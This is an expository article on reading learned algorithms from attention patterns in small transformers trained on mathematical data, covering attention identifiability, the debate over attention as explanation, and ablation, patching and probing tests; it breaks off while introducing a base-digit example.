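# Reading learned algorithms from attention patterns in transformers trained on mathematical data

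## Transformers, mathematical data and the question of what was learned

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and produces another sequence or a single answer. Its characteristic operation is attention, which combines information from different positions in the sequence in proportions that the network computes for each input. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, and today's large language models use this design.

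Mathematicians also train much smaller transformers, on lattice paths, group tables, graphs or elliptic curves. Some of these models almost always give the right answer, but it is harder to say how they reach it. One place to look is the proportions that attention computes, which anyone can print as a table for a given input. Sometimes the table has a visible pattern, and a mathematician can guess an algorithm from it and try to prove that it works. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the zeta map, a classical one-to-one correspondence between lattice paths, and found a procedure that was, to their knowledge, new.

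### From a mathematical object to tokens

A transformer works on tokens, which are symbols from a fixed finite list, so a mathematical object must first be written as a string of tokens. This is easy for a Dyck word, which is already a sequence of n ones and n zeros in which no initial segment has more zeros than ones. If 1 is a step north and 0 is a step east, the word describes a path from (0,0) to (n,n) that never drops below the diagonal. For n = 3 there are five such words, including 110100. In the conference slides *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) list four tokens for their model: 0, 1, and markers for the beginning and end of a sequence.

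The model replaces each token with a vector, here of 128 numbers, from a table learned during training. It then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Attention by itself does not account for order, so without the second vector 110100 and 101010 would be the same input, three ones and three zeros.

The choice of notation can decide whether a model learns a task at all. The permutation that swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is 2143 in the usual one-line notation. Counting the larger entries before each entry gives a second notation, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both strings carry the same information, but the parity of the permutation is the parity of the second string's sum. *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics* (Chau, Jenne and colleagues, 2025) reports that parity is hard for transformers to predict from one-line notation and that they do substantially better with the second.

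### Layers, heads and the attention formula

From here on the model holds one vector at each position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. A layer first applies attention, the only step that moves information between positions, and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately. If the vector at a position is x, attention changes it to x + a and the MLP changes that to x + a + m. (Most transformers also rescale the vectors between these steps.) In the Dyck word model, the MLP consists of a linear map from 128 to 256 numbers, a smooth version of max(0, z) applied to each number z, and a linear map back to 128.

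The attention part consists of one or more heads. A head has three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, and the head computes

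softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. The division by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

Take d = 4 and a position with query (1, 1, 1, 1) that reads three positions:

| Position | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
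| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the attention weights. The head returns 0.665·(1, 0) + 0.245·(0, 1) + 0.090·(1, 1), which is (0.755, 0.335). The layer joins this result with those of any other heads, and another matrix maps the joined vector back to the length of the residual stream.

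Doubling the query doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Training can therefore move a head from blending several positions towards picking out one by making its queries or keys longer. A head's attention map is the table of all its attention weights on one input. The sharper the weights, the closer the map is to a list of the single position each query selects.

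A transformer that translates one sequence into another has an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, every input position can attend to every other. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, and each of its positions can attend only to the output produced so far and to the encoded input. It attends to the input through cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. At each step, a final linear map scores the four possible tokens, and the one with the highest score comes next. Cross-attention is the natural place to look for a learned algorithm because it has a row for every output step and a column for every input position.

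### Exact data

A short program can compute the zeta map of any Dyck word correctly, whereas photographs need people to label them, and people make mistakes. The same program can also generate every Dyck word of a given size. There are 742,900 with n = 13 and 35,357,670 with n = 16, so researchers can test a model on every input at these sizes. Huang and colleagues chose the zeta map for these two reasons and because they wanted a discrete procedure rather than a numerical approximation, however close. An exhaustive check still covers only the sizes checked, while a mathematician wants a result that holds for every n.

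Chau and colleagues gathered nine tasks of this kind, some with up to ten million examples, in the Algebraic Combinatorics Dataset Repository. Several come from open problems, such as how to recognise when one directed graph can be turned into another by a local operation called mutation. Others have textbook solutions. One of these is the Robinson–Schensted–Knuth correspondence, which matches permutations with pairs of number-filled diagrams. None of the small models that Chau and colleagues trained did much better on it than a constant guess. They warn against treating the collection as an ordinary benchmark, since a high score may be worth little if nobody can extract a conjecture from the model.

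### Correct, accurate, faithful

Correctness, accuracy and faithfulness are easily confused when comparing a trained model with an algorithm. An algorithm is correct if it computes the intended function on every input, which has to be proved. A model's accuracy is measured as the share of tested inputs on which it gives the right output. An algorithm's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes how the model reaches its outputs.

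Suppose a transformer correctly sorts all 720 lists of three different digits. One way to sort is selection, which writes down the smallest entry, crosses it out, and repeats. Another is counting, which finds how many entries are smaller than each one and puts it that many places after the first position. Given 5, 2, 8, selection writes 2, then 5, then 8. Counting finds one entry smaller than 5, none smaller than 2 and two smaller than 8, so it produces the same list. Short proofs show that both methods work for lists of any length with distinct entries.

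Proving the counting method correct and measuring the model's accuracy at 100% do not show whether the model counts, because counting and selection agree on every output. A memorised table of 720 answers would pass the same test, but it would contain no answers for lists of four. The two methods differ internally. Counting produces the numbers 1, 0, 2 along the way, while each step of selection depends on what earlier steps have crossed out. Evidence for faithfulness therefore has to come from inside the model. Faithfulness will also often be a matter of degree. Huang and colleagues proved their zeta map algorithm correct and still describe the transformer it came from as running a "fuzzy" version of it.

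A program can also score perfectly on a test set without solving the problem correctly, even when its code is there to read. Chau and colleagues asked language models to write Python programs that predict Schubert structure constants, whole numbers that depend on three permutations and arise from multiplying certain polynomials. Some programs scored 100% on the test set by relying on how the data were made. The length of a permutation is the number of pairs in it that are out of order. When a structure constant is nonzero, the lengths of the first two permutations add up to the length of the third, so the sum of all three lengths is even. Chau and colleagues had produced their zero cases by applying one transposition to a nonzero case, which always makes the sum odd, so parity alone was enough to separate the zero cases from the nonzero ones.

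The rule does not hold for structure constants. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives two small examples in which the constant for 213, 213 and 312 is 1 and the constant for 213, 213 and 231 is 0, although the lengths sum to 4 in both. Chau and colleagues have since repaired the dataset, but the flaw would have been much harder to notice with a neural network instead of a readable program.

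### Ninety-nine per cent on Kronecker coefficients

Huang and colleagues say in their slides that high accuracy alone "teaches us nothing about combinatorics". The Kronecker coefficients support this claim. The symmetric group consists of all permutations of n objects, and the building blocks of its representations correspond to the partitions of n, which are the ways of writing n as a sum of positive whole numbers in descending order. The product of two building blocks splits into building blocks again, and the Kronecker coefficient of three partitions is the number of times the third block occurs in the product of the first two. Murnaghan asked in 1938 what these numbers count, and no general answer is known. Even deciding whether a given coefficient is zero is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer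 scientists believe have none.

Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, trained a transformer to make that decision. Each part of a partition is a token, and each partition is padded with zeros to n entries, so the input is 3n tokens long. The position vectors mark only which of the three partitions a token belongs to, which loses no information because the parts are in descending order. The model has twelve attention blocks of eight heads each and no decoder, because it outputs only one decision. Its accuracy on held-out triples was 99.42% for n = 12, 99.65% for n = 13 and 99.06% for n = 14, which is 2.3, 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points better than the best earlier model.

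The formulas in the same paper are based instead on a score from 0 to 100, the b-loading, which Butbaia and colleagues compute for each partition from its distances to all the other partitions of n. For n = 6, the extremes (6) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) score 100, and (3, 2, 1) scores 0. A simple statistical fit for n = 14 gives a rule that predicts a nonzero coefficient if the three partitions' scores add up to less than about 85. The rule is right about 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering "nonzero", and no cut-off on the total does better than about 85%.

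The readable rule is wrong about one time in six, and Butbaia and colleagues leave the interpretation of the accurate model to future work. Even if the rule behind that model were known, 99% accuracy would not satisfy a mathematician if the rule had exceptions. There are 2,460,375 triples of partitions of 14, so an error rate of 0.94% over all of them would mean about 23,000 wrong predictions, with no indication of which ones. A weaker statement that always holds is more valuable, and the b-loadings provide one. If a triple's total b-loading is below the smallest total at which any zero coefficient occurs, its coefficient is nonzero. For n = 20 this settles 31.8% of all triples, though finding the threshold requires computing the coefficients themselves.

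Zeng and colleagues returned to these coefficients with a system in which a language model trains small models, interprets them and proposes conjectures. Decision trees put most of their weight on the largest part of each partition, which led the system to an inequality that Murnaghan had already found. Further classifiers led to another published bound. The remaining finding is an empirical tendency, with exceptions, for triples with more distinct parts to have larger coefficients. These findings do not explain what the coefficients count.

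### An early success with attribution

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies et al., *Nature*, 2021) showed that mathematicians can use a network as a guide without anyone knowing its algorithm. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes the procedure as a loop. Mathematicians suspect that one quantity depends on another and train a network to predict the first from features of the second. If the network succeeds, they apply attribution, which estimates how strongly each input feature influences the prediction, for instance by taking the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. They use the influential features to form a sharper conjecture, then repeat the process.

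In knot theory this led to a theorem connecting algebraic and geometric invariants. The second case concerned Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, each of which belongs to a pair of permutations. The combinatorial invariance conjecture says that the polynomial depends only on the pattern of order relations among the permutations between the two, and Davies and colleagues found a candidate algorithm for computing it from that pattern. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* recounts that Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved the conjecture for one coefficient of the polynomial in 2026. Zeng and colleagues report that an OpenAI preprint of 24 September 2026 resolved it entirely.

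The knot theorem rests on its proof, so it hardly mattered whether attribution faithfully described the network's computation. Attribution only had to identify the right features. It ranks inputs but does not show in what order a network uses them or what it does with them. A cross-attention map has an order, with one row per output token, so it can suggest a procedure rather than just a list of variables. However, a large weight does not by itself show what passed between two positions or whether the answer depended on it.

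## What an attention map records and what it leaves out

An attention map shows the weights that a head computes from its queries and keys, but not the values it takes from each position. Two heads with identical maps can therefore do different jobs. One might pass the decoder information about whether a position holds a 1 or a 0, and the other about where that position is in the word.

### Where a head reads and what it carries

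Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, separate the weights from what the head carries by rearranging the attention formula. The matrix that maps the joined results of all heads back to the residual stream splits into one piece per head, W_O. Because matrix multiplication is linear, a head can apply W_O to each value before adding them up instead of afterwards. Its output at position i is then

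yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢₙ f(xₙ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b)W_O

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, W_V is the value matrix and b is a constant that many implementations add. The query and key matrices affect only the weights α, and the value and output matrices affect only f.

Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), so even a very large weight adds almost nothing when f(xⱼ) is close to zero:

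| Position | Attention weight | f(x) | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | (0.02, 0) | (0.018, 0) | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.06 | (3, 0) | (0.18, 0) | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.04 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.16) | 0.16 |

The head's output is (0.198, 0.16). Without the first position's contribution it would be (0.18, 0.16), although that position has 90% of the attention.

Trained models do this too, plausibly because the weights must sum to 1. A head with nothing useful to collect cannot lower all its weights, but it can put them on a position where f(x) is near zero. Clark and colleagues had suggested that BERT, a language model from 2018 with 144 heads, uses its separator token in this way. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For the separator, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so f(x) tended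 to be shorter where the weight was larger. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for ordinary tokens. The special tokens and punctuation marks stood out in the attention maps, but they contributed little when measured by the weight times the length of f(x).

Common words also contribute less in BERT, which the attention maps do not show. The more common a word is, the shorter its f(x) tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank. The corresponding correlation for attention weights was only 0.06.

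Kobayashi and colleagues also examined cross-attention in a model that translates German into English. They matched each English word with the German word that received the largest weight and compared the result with human alignments. The error rate was 29.8% in the best layer, and it fell to 25.0% when they used the length of αf(x) instead of the weight. The choice of which row of the map to use for each English word mattered even more. In early decoder layers, the attention at each step tended to fall on the source of the word just written, and in later layers on the source of the word about to be written. Always assigning a row to the word about to be written gave an error rate of 47.7% at best. Reading an algorithm off a cross-attention map poses the same problem, since a shift of one row can turn a correct rule into a wrong one.

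A contribution's length is also an incomplete measure of its effect. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may ignore the direction a contribution points in.

### A position is not its token

The columns of an attention map are usually labeled with the input tokens. These labels are accurate in the first layer, because each vector depends only on its token and position. In later layers, each vector may also contain information from other positions.

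An encoder head reading the Dyck word 110100 might, at position 4, give a weight of 1/4 to each of the first four positions, with a value of +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. It would then return (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 2/4, the surplus of ones over zeros so far, divided by the position number. The token at position 4 is a 1, which does not determine this surplus. If the decoder later attends to position 4, it may be using the token, the surplus or both, and the map looks the same in each case. An empty column is also ambiguous, because the decoder may have no use for that token, or the encoder may already have copied the relevant information to another position.

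Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much BERT mixes information across positions by measuring how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token. They expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. The median share of the position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and final layer. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share at 30% of positions. These figures come from gradients, so they describe sensitivity to small changes rather than amounts of information. A linear map followed by a search for the closest input token still recovered 93% of the original tokens from the last layer's vectors. A column label in an attention map therefore usually identifies the token the vector started from, but by the later layers the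 vector also depends heavily on other tokens.

The model that Huang and colleagues interpreted has only one encoder layer, so it mixes its input fewer times than BERT does, but that mixing still happens before the cross-attention.

### When different weights give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that, for long enough sequences, a head's output does not determine its attention weights. In their terms, the weights are not identifiable.

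Let a = (a₁, …, aₛ) be one row of an attention map over s positions, and let T be the matrix whose rows are f(x₁), …, f(xₛ). The head's output for this row is aT. Each row of T is computed from a value vector of length d, the head dimension, so at most d rows of T can be linearly independent, however long the sequence is. The proof involves finding a change u to the attention weights a that leaves the output unchanged.

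1. The output stays the same if uT = 0, because then (a + u)T = aT. The solutions u form a space of dimension at least s − d.
2. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of u must sum to 0. This adds one equation and leaves a space of dimension at least s − d − 1.
3. No weight may be negative. Softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough multiple of u always meets this condition.

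If s is greater than d + 1, infinitely many rows of attention weights produce exactly the same output. The rest of the model receives only that output, so its answer is the same too.

The smallest case is a head with d = 1 that reads three positions. Let their transformed values be 0, 2 and 1. The change u = (1, 1, −2) sums to 0, and it leaves the output alone because 1·0 + 1·2 − 2·1 = 0. Adding 0.39 times u to the first row of weights below gives the second:

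| | Position 1 (value 0) | Position 2 (value 2) | Position 3 (value 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Second map | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A mathematician might guess the rule "take position 3" from the first map and "average positions 1 and 2" from the second. Both rules give the right number here because the third value is the average of the other two. If each position has a second number, so that the values are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), the output becomes (1.00, 0.80) for the first map and (1.00, 0.02) for the second. The output now determines the weights. Its second entry is the weight on position 3, its first entry then gives the weight on position 2, and the remaining weight is on position 1.

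Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of a row of weights that T sends to zero, and they call the remainder effective attention. Both maps in the table have the same effective attention, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which still produces 1.00. Its entries sum to only 0.6, however, and in other cases some are negative, so effective weights are not proportions. In BERT, whose heads have dimension 64, the raw and effective weights coincided for shorter inputs and agreed less as the text got longer. In the middle layers, the separator's large share of attention disappeared from the effective weights, much as it did when Kobayashi and colleagues took the vectors' lengths into account.

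Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, define a variant whose entries still sum to 1. It gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for both maps in the table. They also claim to prove that the entries are never negative, but with the table's three values, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, −0.15, 0.33). Both methods choose one row from all those with the same output, but it is not always a row that a head could have produced.

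### Twenty-eight positions and 128 dimensions

The interpreted zeta map model takes Dyck words of 26 letters, which become 28 positions with the start and end markers. Its vectors have 128 entries. The usual design splits these entries among the heads, so this model's single head has dimension 128. The proof requires more than 129 positions, so it does not produce any alternative weights here.

The larger models that Huang and colleagues trained first, by contrast, have vectors of length 256 and eight heads, which leaves 32 dimensions per head. Words with n = 16 take up 34 positions, the shortest length at which the proof guarantees alternatives. Reducing the model to one head therefore had a benefit besides leaving fewer maps to look at.

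The small model's weights may still not be identifiable. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) states that weights are identifiable whenever the sequence is no longer than the value vector, but this is true only if the rows of T are linearly independent. In the three-position example, the values (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 1) have two entries each but lie on a line, so moving the weights along u = (1, 1, −2) still doesn't change the output. Similarly, if the zeta map model's encoder gave several positions nearly the same vector, weight could move between them with hardly any effect on the output. Anyone with the trained model can check for this by computing the rank of the 28-by-128 matrix T for each input and measuring how close T is to a matrix of lower rank.

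If the rank is 28 for every input, the head's output determines its attention weights. The model's answer may not be enough to determine them, because only the highest-scoring of the four tokens counts at each step, and many different head outputs lead to the same token. The rank condition also applies only to a fixed model, and a second model trained from another seed could have different maps and be just as accurate.

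The proof allows any positive weights that sum to 1, but a real head must compute its weights from queries and keys. This restriction favours identifiability, because some of the alternative maps may be ones that no choice of queries and keys could produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers* criticises Brunner and colleagues for leaving out this restriction and finds that the length of the keys also affects identifiability.

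### "Attention is not explanation"

Language researchers had argued over the value of attention maps before this proof appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, meaning that they show why a model made its prediction. They expected faithful weights to agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights to change the prediction. Most of their models were recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text word by word in both directions, then applied a single attention layer. The models classified texts, answered questions and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

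Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and was about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, these correlations rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the low correlations, because each of its vectors may contain information from the whole text. Mixing causes the same difficulty in a transformer.

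They then changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. For each text they shuffled the weights 100 times, and in many cases the prediction barely moved, even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words decide the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

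In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so there was no guarantee that any single trained model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as one possible explanation of a prediction, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false. They add that a yes-or-no classifier reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, which many different weightings can produce.

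Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on recurrent classifiers. In the first, they made all the attention weights equal. This barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) on two news datasets. On one of them, it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Because attention had so little effect on these datasets, altering it could not prove much, and they dropped both. The second test compared eight models trained from different seeds. On the diabetes records without a positive diagnosis, the attention maps varied so much between seeds that the alternative maps found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.

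For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, it scored 0.404 with equal attention weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with fixed weights taken from the original recurrent model. The recurrent model's weights must therefore contain information about which words matter, and a different network can use it.

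In the fourth test they trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. They had considerable success. On film reviews, the imitator reached an F1 score of 0.906 with clearly different maps, compared with 0.902 for the original. However, for a similar change in predictions, the maps differed less than those found in Jain and Wallace's search. The simpler network also performed poorly with weights from such imitators. It scored only 0.503 on the diabetes records and 0.700 on film reviews, compared with 0.863 on film reviews with equal weights. On the anaemia records, though, the imitator's weights were as useful as the original ones.

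Much of the disagreement comes from the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace mean a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an explanation can be plausible, meaning it makes sense to people even if the model did not work that way, and that plausible explanations need not be unique. They concede that their results should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in an attention map cautious. Both papers therefore support the view that learned weights can contain real information about a task, but that a plausible map may not describe how the model reached its answer.

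Neither paper tested models that write out a sequence, so their results should be applied to the zeta map with care. An alternative map for that task would have to preserve 26 output tokens in the right order, a much stricter requirement than preserving one number. Later attempts to find alternative maps also suggest that success depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the method of training an imitator to question answering and sentence inference and did not obtain different maps. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternatives were harder to obtain for models also trained to fill in masked words, on all but one of its datasets.

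### Attention as evidence in 2026

By 2026 the usual view was that an attention map can suggest a hypothesis about a model but cannot confirm it. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace how researchers moved from looking at maps to removing heads and measuring the effect. They credit Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) with arguing that such causal intervention is necessary. That overstates the 2019 paper, which distinguishes plausible from faithful explanations but recommends four tests of its own.

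In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, Singh (2026) scores 21 attention methods and related designs for interpretability from 1 to 10. Standard attention gets a 6. Its weights can be inspected, but Singh does not count this as causal understanding. No method gets a 10, which would require a full causal account of what the heads do. Singh acknowledges that the scores are one person's judgement.

Huang and colleagues cite both 2019 papers and state that attention patterns alone do not prove a mechanism. They therefore used their zeta map model's attention maps to form a hypothesis, then tested it by blocking part of the cross-attention and examining the encoder's vectors.

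## Ablation, patching and probing as tests of a reading

Huang and colleagues used ablation when they blocked part of their model's cross-attention. Ablation means removing or masking part of a model to see whether performance suffers. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one from another input to see whether the answer changes accordingly. A linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, is a linear map trained to predict some quantity, such as the surplus of ones over zeros, from the model's internal vectors. Ablation can show that performance depends on a part, and patching can show what information the part passes on, but a probe can show only that the information is present in the vectors.

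### Two ways to hide a position

Researchers can stop a head from reading a position either before or after the softmax. Masking sets the position's score to minus infinity (in practice a number like −10⁹) before the softmax, so its weight becomes 0 and the other weights grow to keep the total at 1. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) explains that each remaining weight is divided by the sum of the remaining weights. Setting the position's weight to 0 after the softmax instead leaves the other weights unchanged.

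The two edits give quite different results for the head from the first section, whose values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.755, 0.335) |
| Score of position 1 masked | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | (0.269, 1.000) |
| Weight of position 1 set to zero | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.090, 0.335) |

Let α be the weight of the hidden position, f its transformed value and m the weighted average of the other positions' transformed values. Zeroing the weight changes the output by −αf, and masking the score changes it by α(m − f). Masking therefore has no effect when f equals m, however large α is. For example, suppose the weights are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 and the values are 0, 2 and 1. Masking the third position leaves the output at 1.00, because the other two values average to 1, while zeroing its weight lowers the output to 0.20.

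*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the edits on a transformer that controls a simulated robot. The transformer's input begins with a marker that receives a large share of the attention. Masking the marker changed the planned movements by a median of 0.036 over 15 starting states. Keeping the attention weights but setting the marker's value to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing its weight, changed them by a median of 0.238. Replacing the marker's value with the one from another observation barely changed them (0.003). The model therefore depends on a contribution from the marker that is nearly the same for every input and so carries almost no information about the scene in front of the robot.

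Zheng and colleagues found that masking changed the attention layers' immediate output about 1.9 times as much as zeroing did, so the larger weights on the other positions do not make up for the missing contribution. They do not know why masking still changed the final movements less than zeroing did.

### Necessity and unnatural states

Ablation also works on larger parts, such as a whole head or layer. The simplest method replaces the part's output with zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model. Mean ablation instead uses the part's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input, picked at random.

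Suppose a head returns +1 when it reads a 1 and −1 when it reads a 0. Its average over all letters of all Dyck words is 0, so mean and zero ablation are the same here, and both give later layers a number the head never produces. Resampling gives them +1 or −1. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling probably the most principled method for this reason. Mean and resample ablation also remove less than zero ablation. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete information that varies between inputs and keep whatever is constant. A part like the robot's marker would look important under zero ablation and unimportant under resampling, and only the second result would matter to someone looking for an algorithm.

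Accuracy may fall after an ablation because the model needed specific information from the ablated part, because it needed only a constant that the part supplied, or because the replacement gave later layers inputs unlike those in training. Comparing several replacements helps distinguish these causes.

An ablation that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part may do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which become active when researchers disable the head that normally does their job. In one study, the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. Kadem and Zheng trace the problem to these tests' assumption that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present. If two heads are interchangeable, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has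 a large effect.

### What patching measures

Patching takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates them with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean input and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The first run saves the internal values for the clean input, and the second records the output for the corrupted input. The third repeats the corrupted run with one internal value copied from the clean run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied value carries information that distinguishes the two inputs.

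Researchers usually measure the shift with the logit difference, LD, which is the model's score for the clean answer minus its score for the corrupted one. The normalised effect is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A high value can be misleading, because a patch that only damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and so raise the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the two scores separately. They advise against relying on accuracy in the early stages, because a part can contribute substantially without changing the answer.

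An effect near 1 means that the clean value is sufficient to restore the answer in an otherwise corrupted run. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the clean value is necessary. The two directions can disagree, as they do when a later part C depends on two earlier parts A and B:

| | Clean A copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
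| C needs only one of A and B | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Sufficiency alone is weak evidence of where a model computes its answer. Copying the entire residual stream at the output position just before the final linear map always restores the clean answer, because the earlier layers have already computed it by that point.

The result of a patch also depends on the donor, the input that supplies the replacement value. For the Colosseum prompt, patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same prompt in Italian locates parts that deal with the language. Changing only one property of a sentence is hard, but in exact mathematical data, such as base-B digits or elliptic curves, a researcher can often change one input number and calculate what the answer should become.

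Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the token vectors instead of choosing a second input. Zhang and Nanda found that this choice can change the conclusion. When they looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, adding noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another subject did. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms.

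Using values from real inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a mixture of two real runs may be a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found departures from normal states across a wide range of methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews a related dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a few directions within a vector can succeed through a normally dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues questioned how often this happens.

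### Why a decodable quantity need not be used

To fit a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs and save the vector at one position and layer. They then fit a linear map from these vectors to the quantity they are looking for and test the map on other inputs. For numerical quantities they usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the mean. A high R² means that a linear map can extract the quantity, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that it does not show that the model itself does so.

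Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a case where the model did not need the probed quantity. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help. A small probing network could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the original network was trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with. Starting with random word vectors instead lowered accuracy on mixed-tense data from 82.5% to 61.4%.

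A model can also fail to use information it needs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer with 73.9% accuracy when the model had given a wrong one.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because random matrices still carry the input forward. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends comparing a probe with one fitted to a randomly initialised network of the same design. With guessing as the only baseline, researchers would credit the model with structure that was already in the input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules and found that an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained one on every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained copy could design good molecules, so training had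 taught the network something that these probes could not detect.

Probes are more informative when the quantity is absent at first and appears at a definite point. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a two-layer transformer on rows of binary cells, where each new cell is the parity of three old ones. Linear probes predicted the parity at chance level until after the second layer, where they reached 98.4%. No linear map can compute parity from the three bits, so the probe could not have computed it if the vectors had contained only the bits. Removing either layer ruined the predictions, but this reveals little about what each layer does. The probes showed that information about the neighbouring cells arrives in the first layer and the parity appears in the second. Gray claims only that the model computes parity, and accepts that other circuits could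 also compute it.

### Digits in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied all three tests to one small model. The input consists of a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. The output is the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

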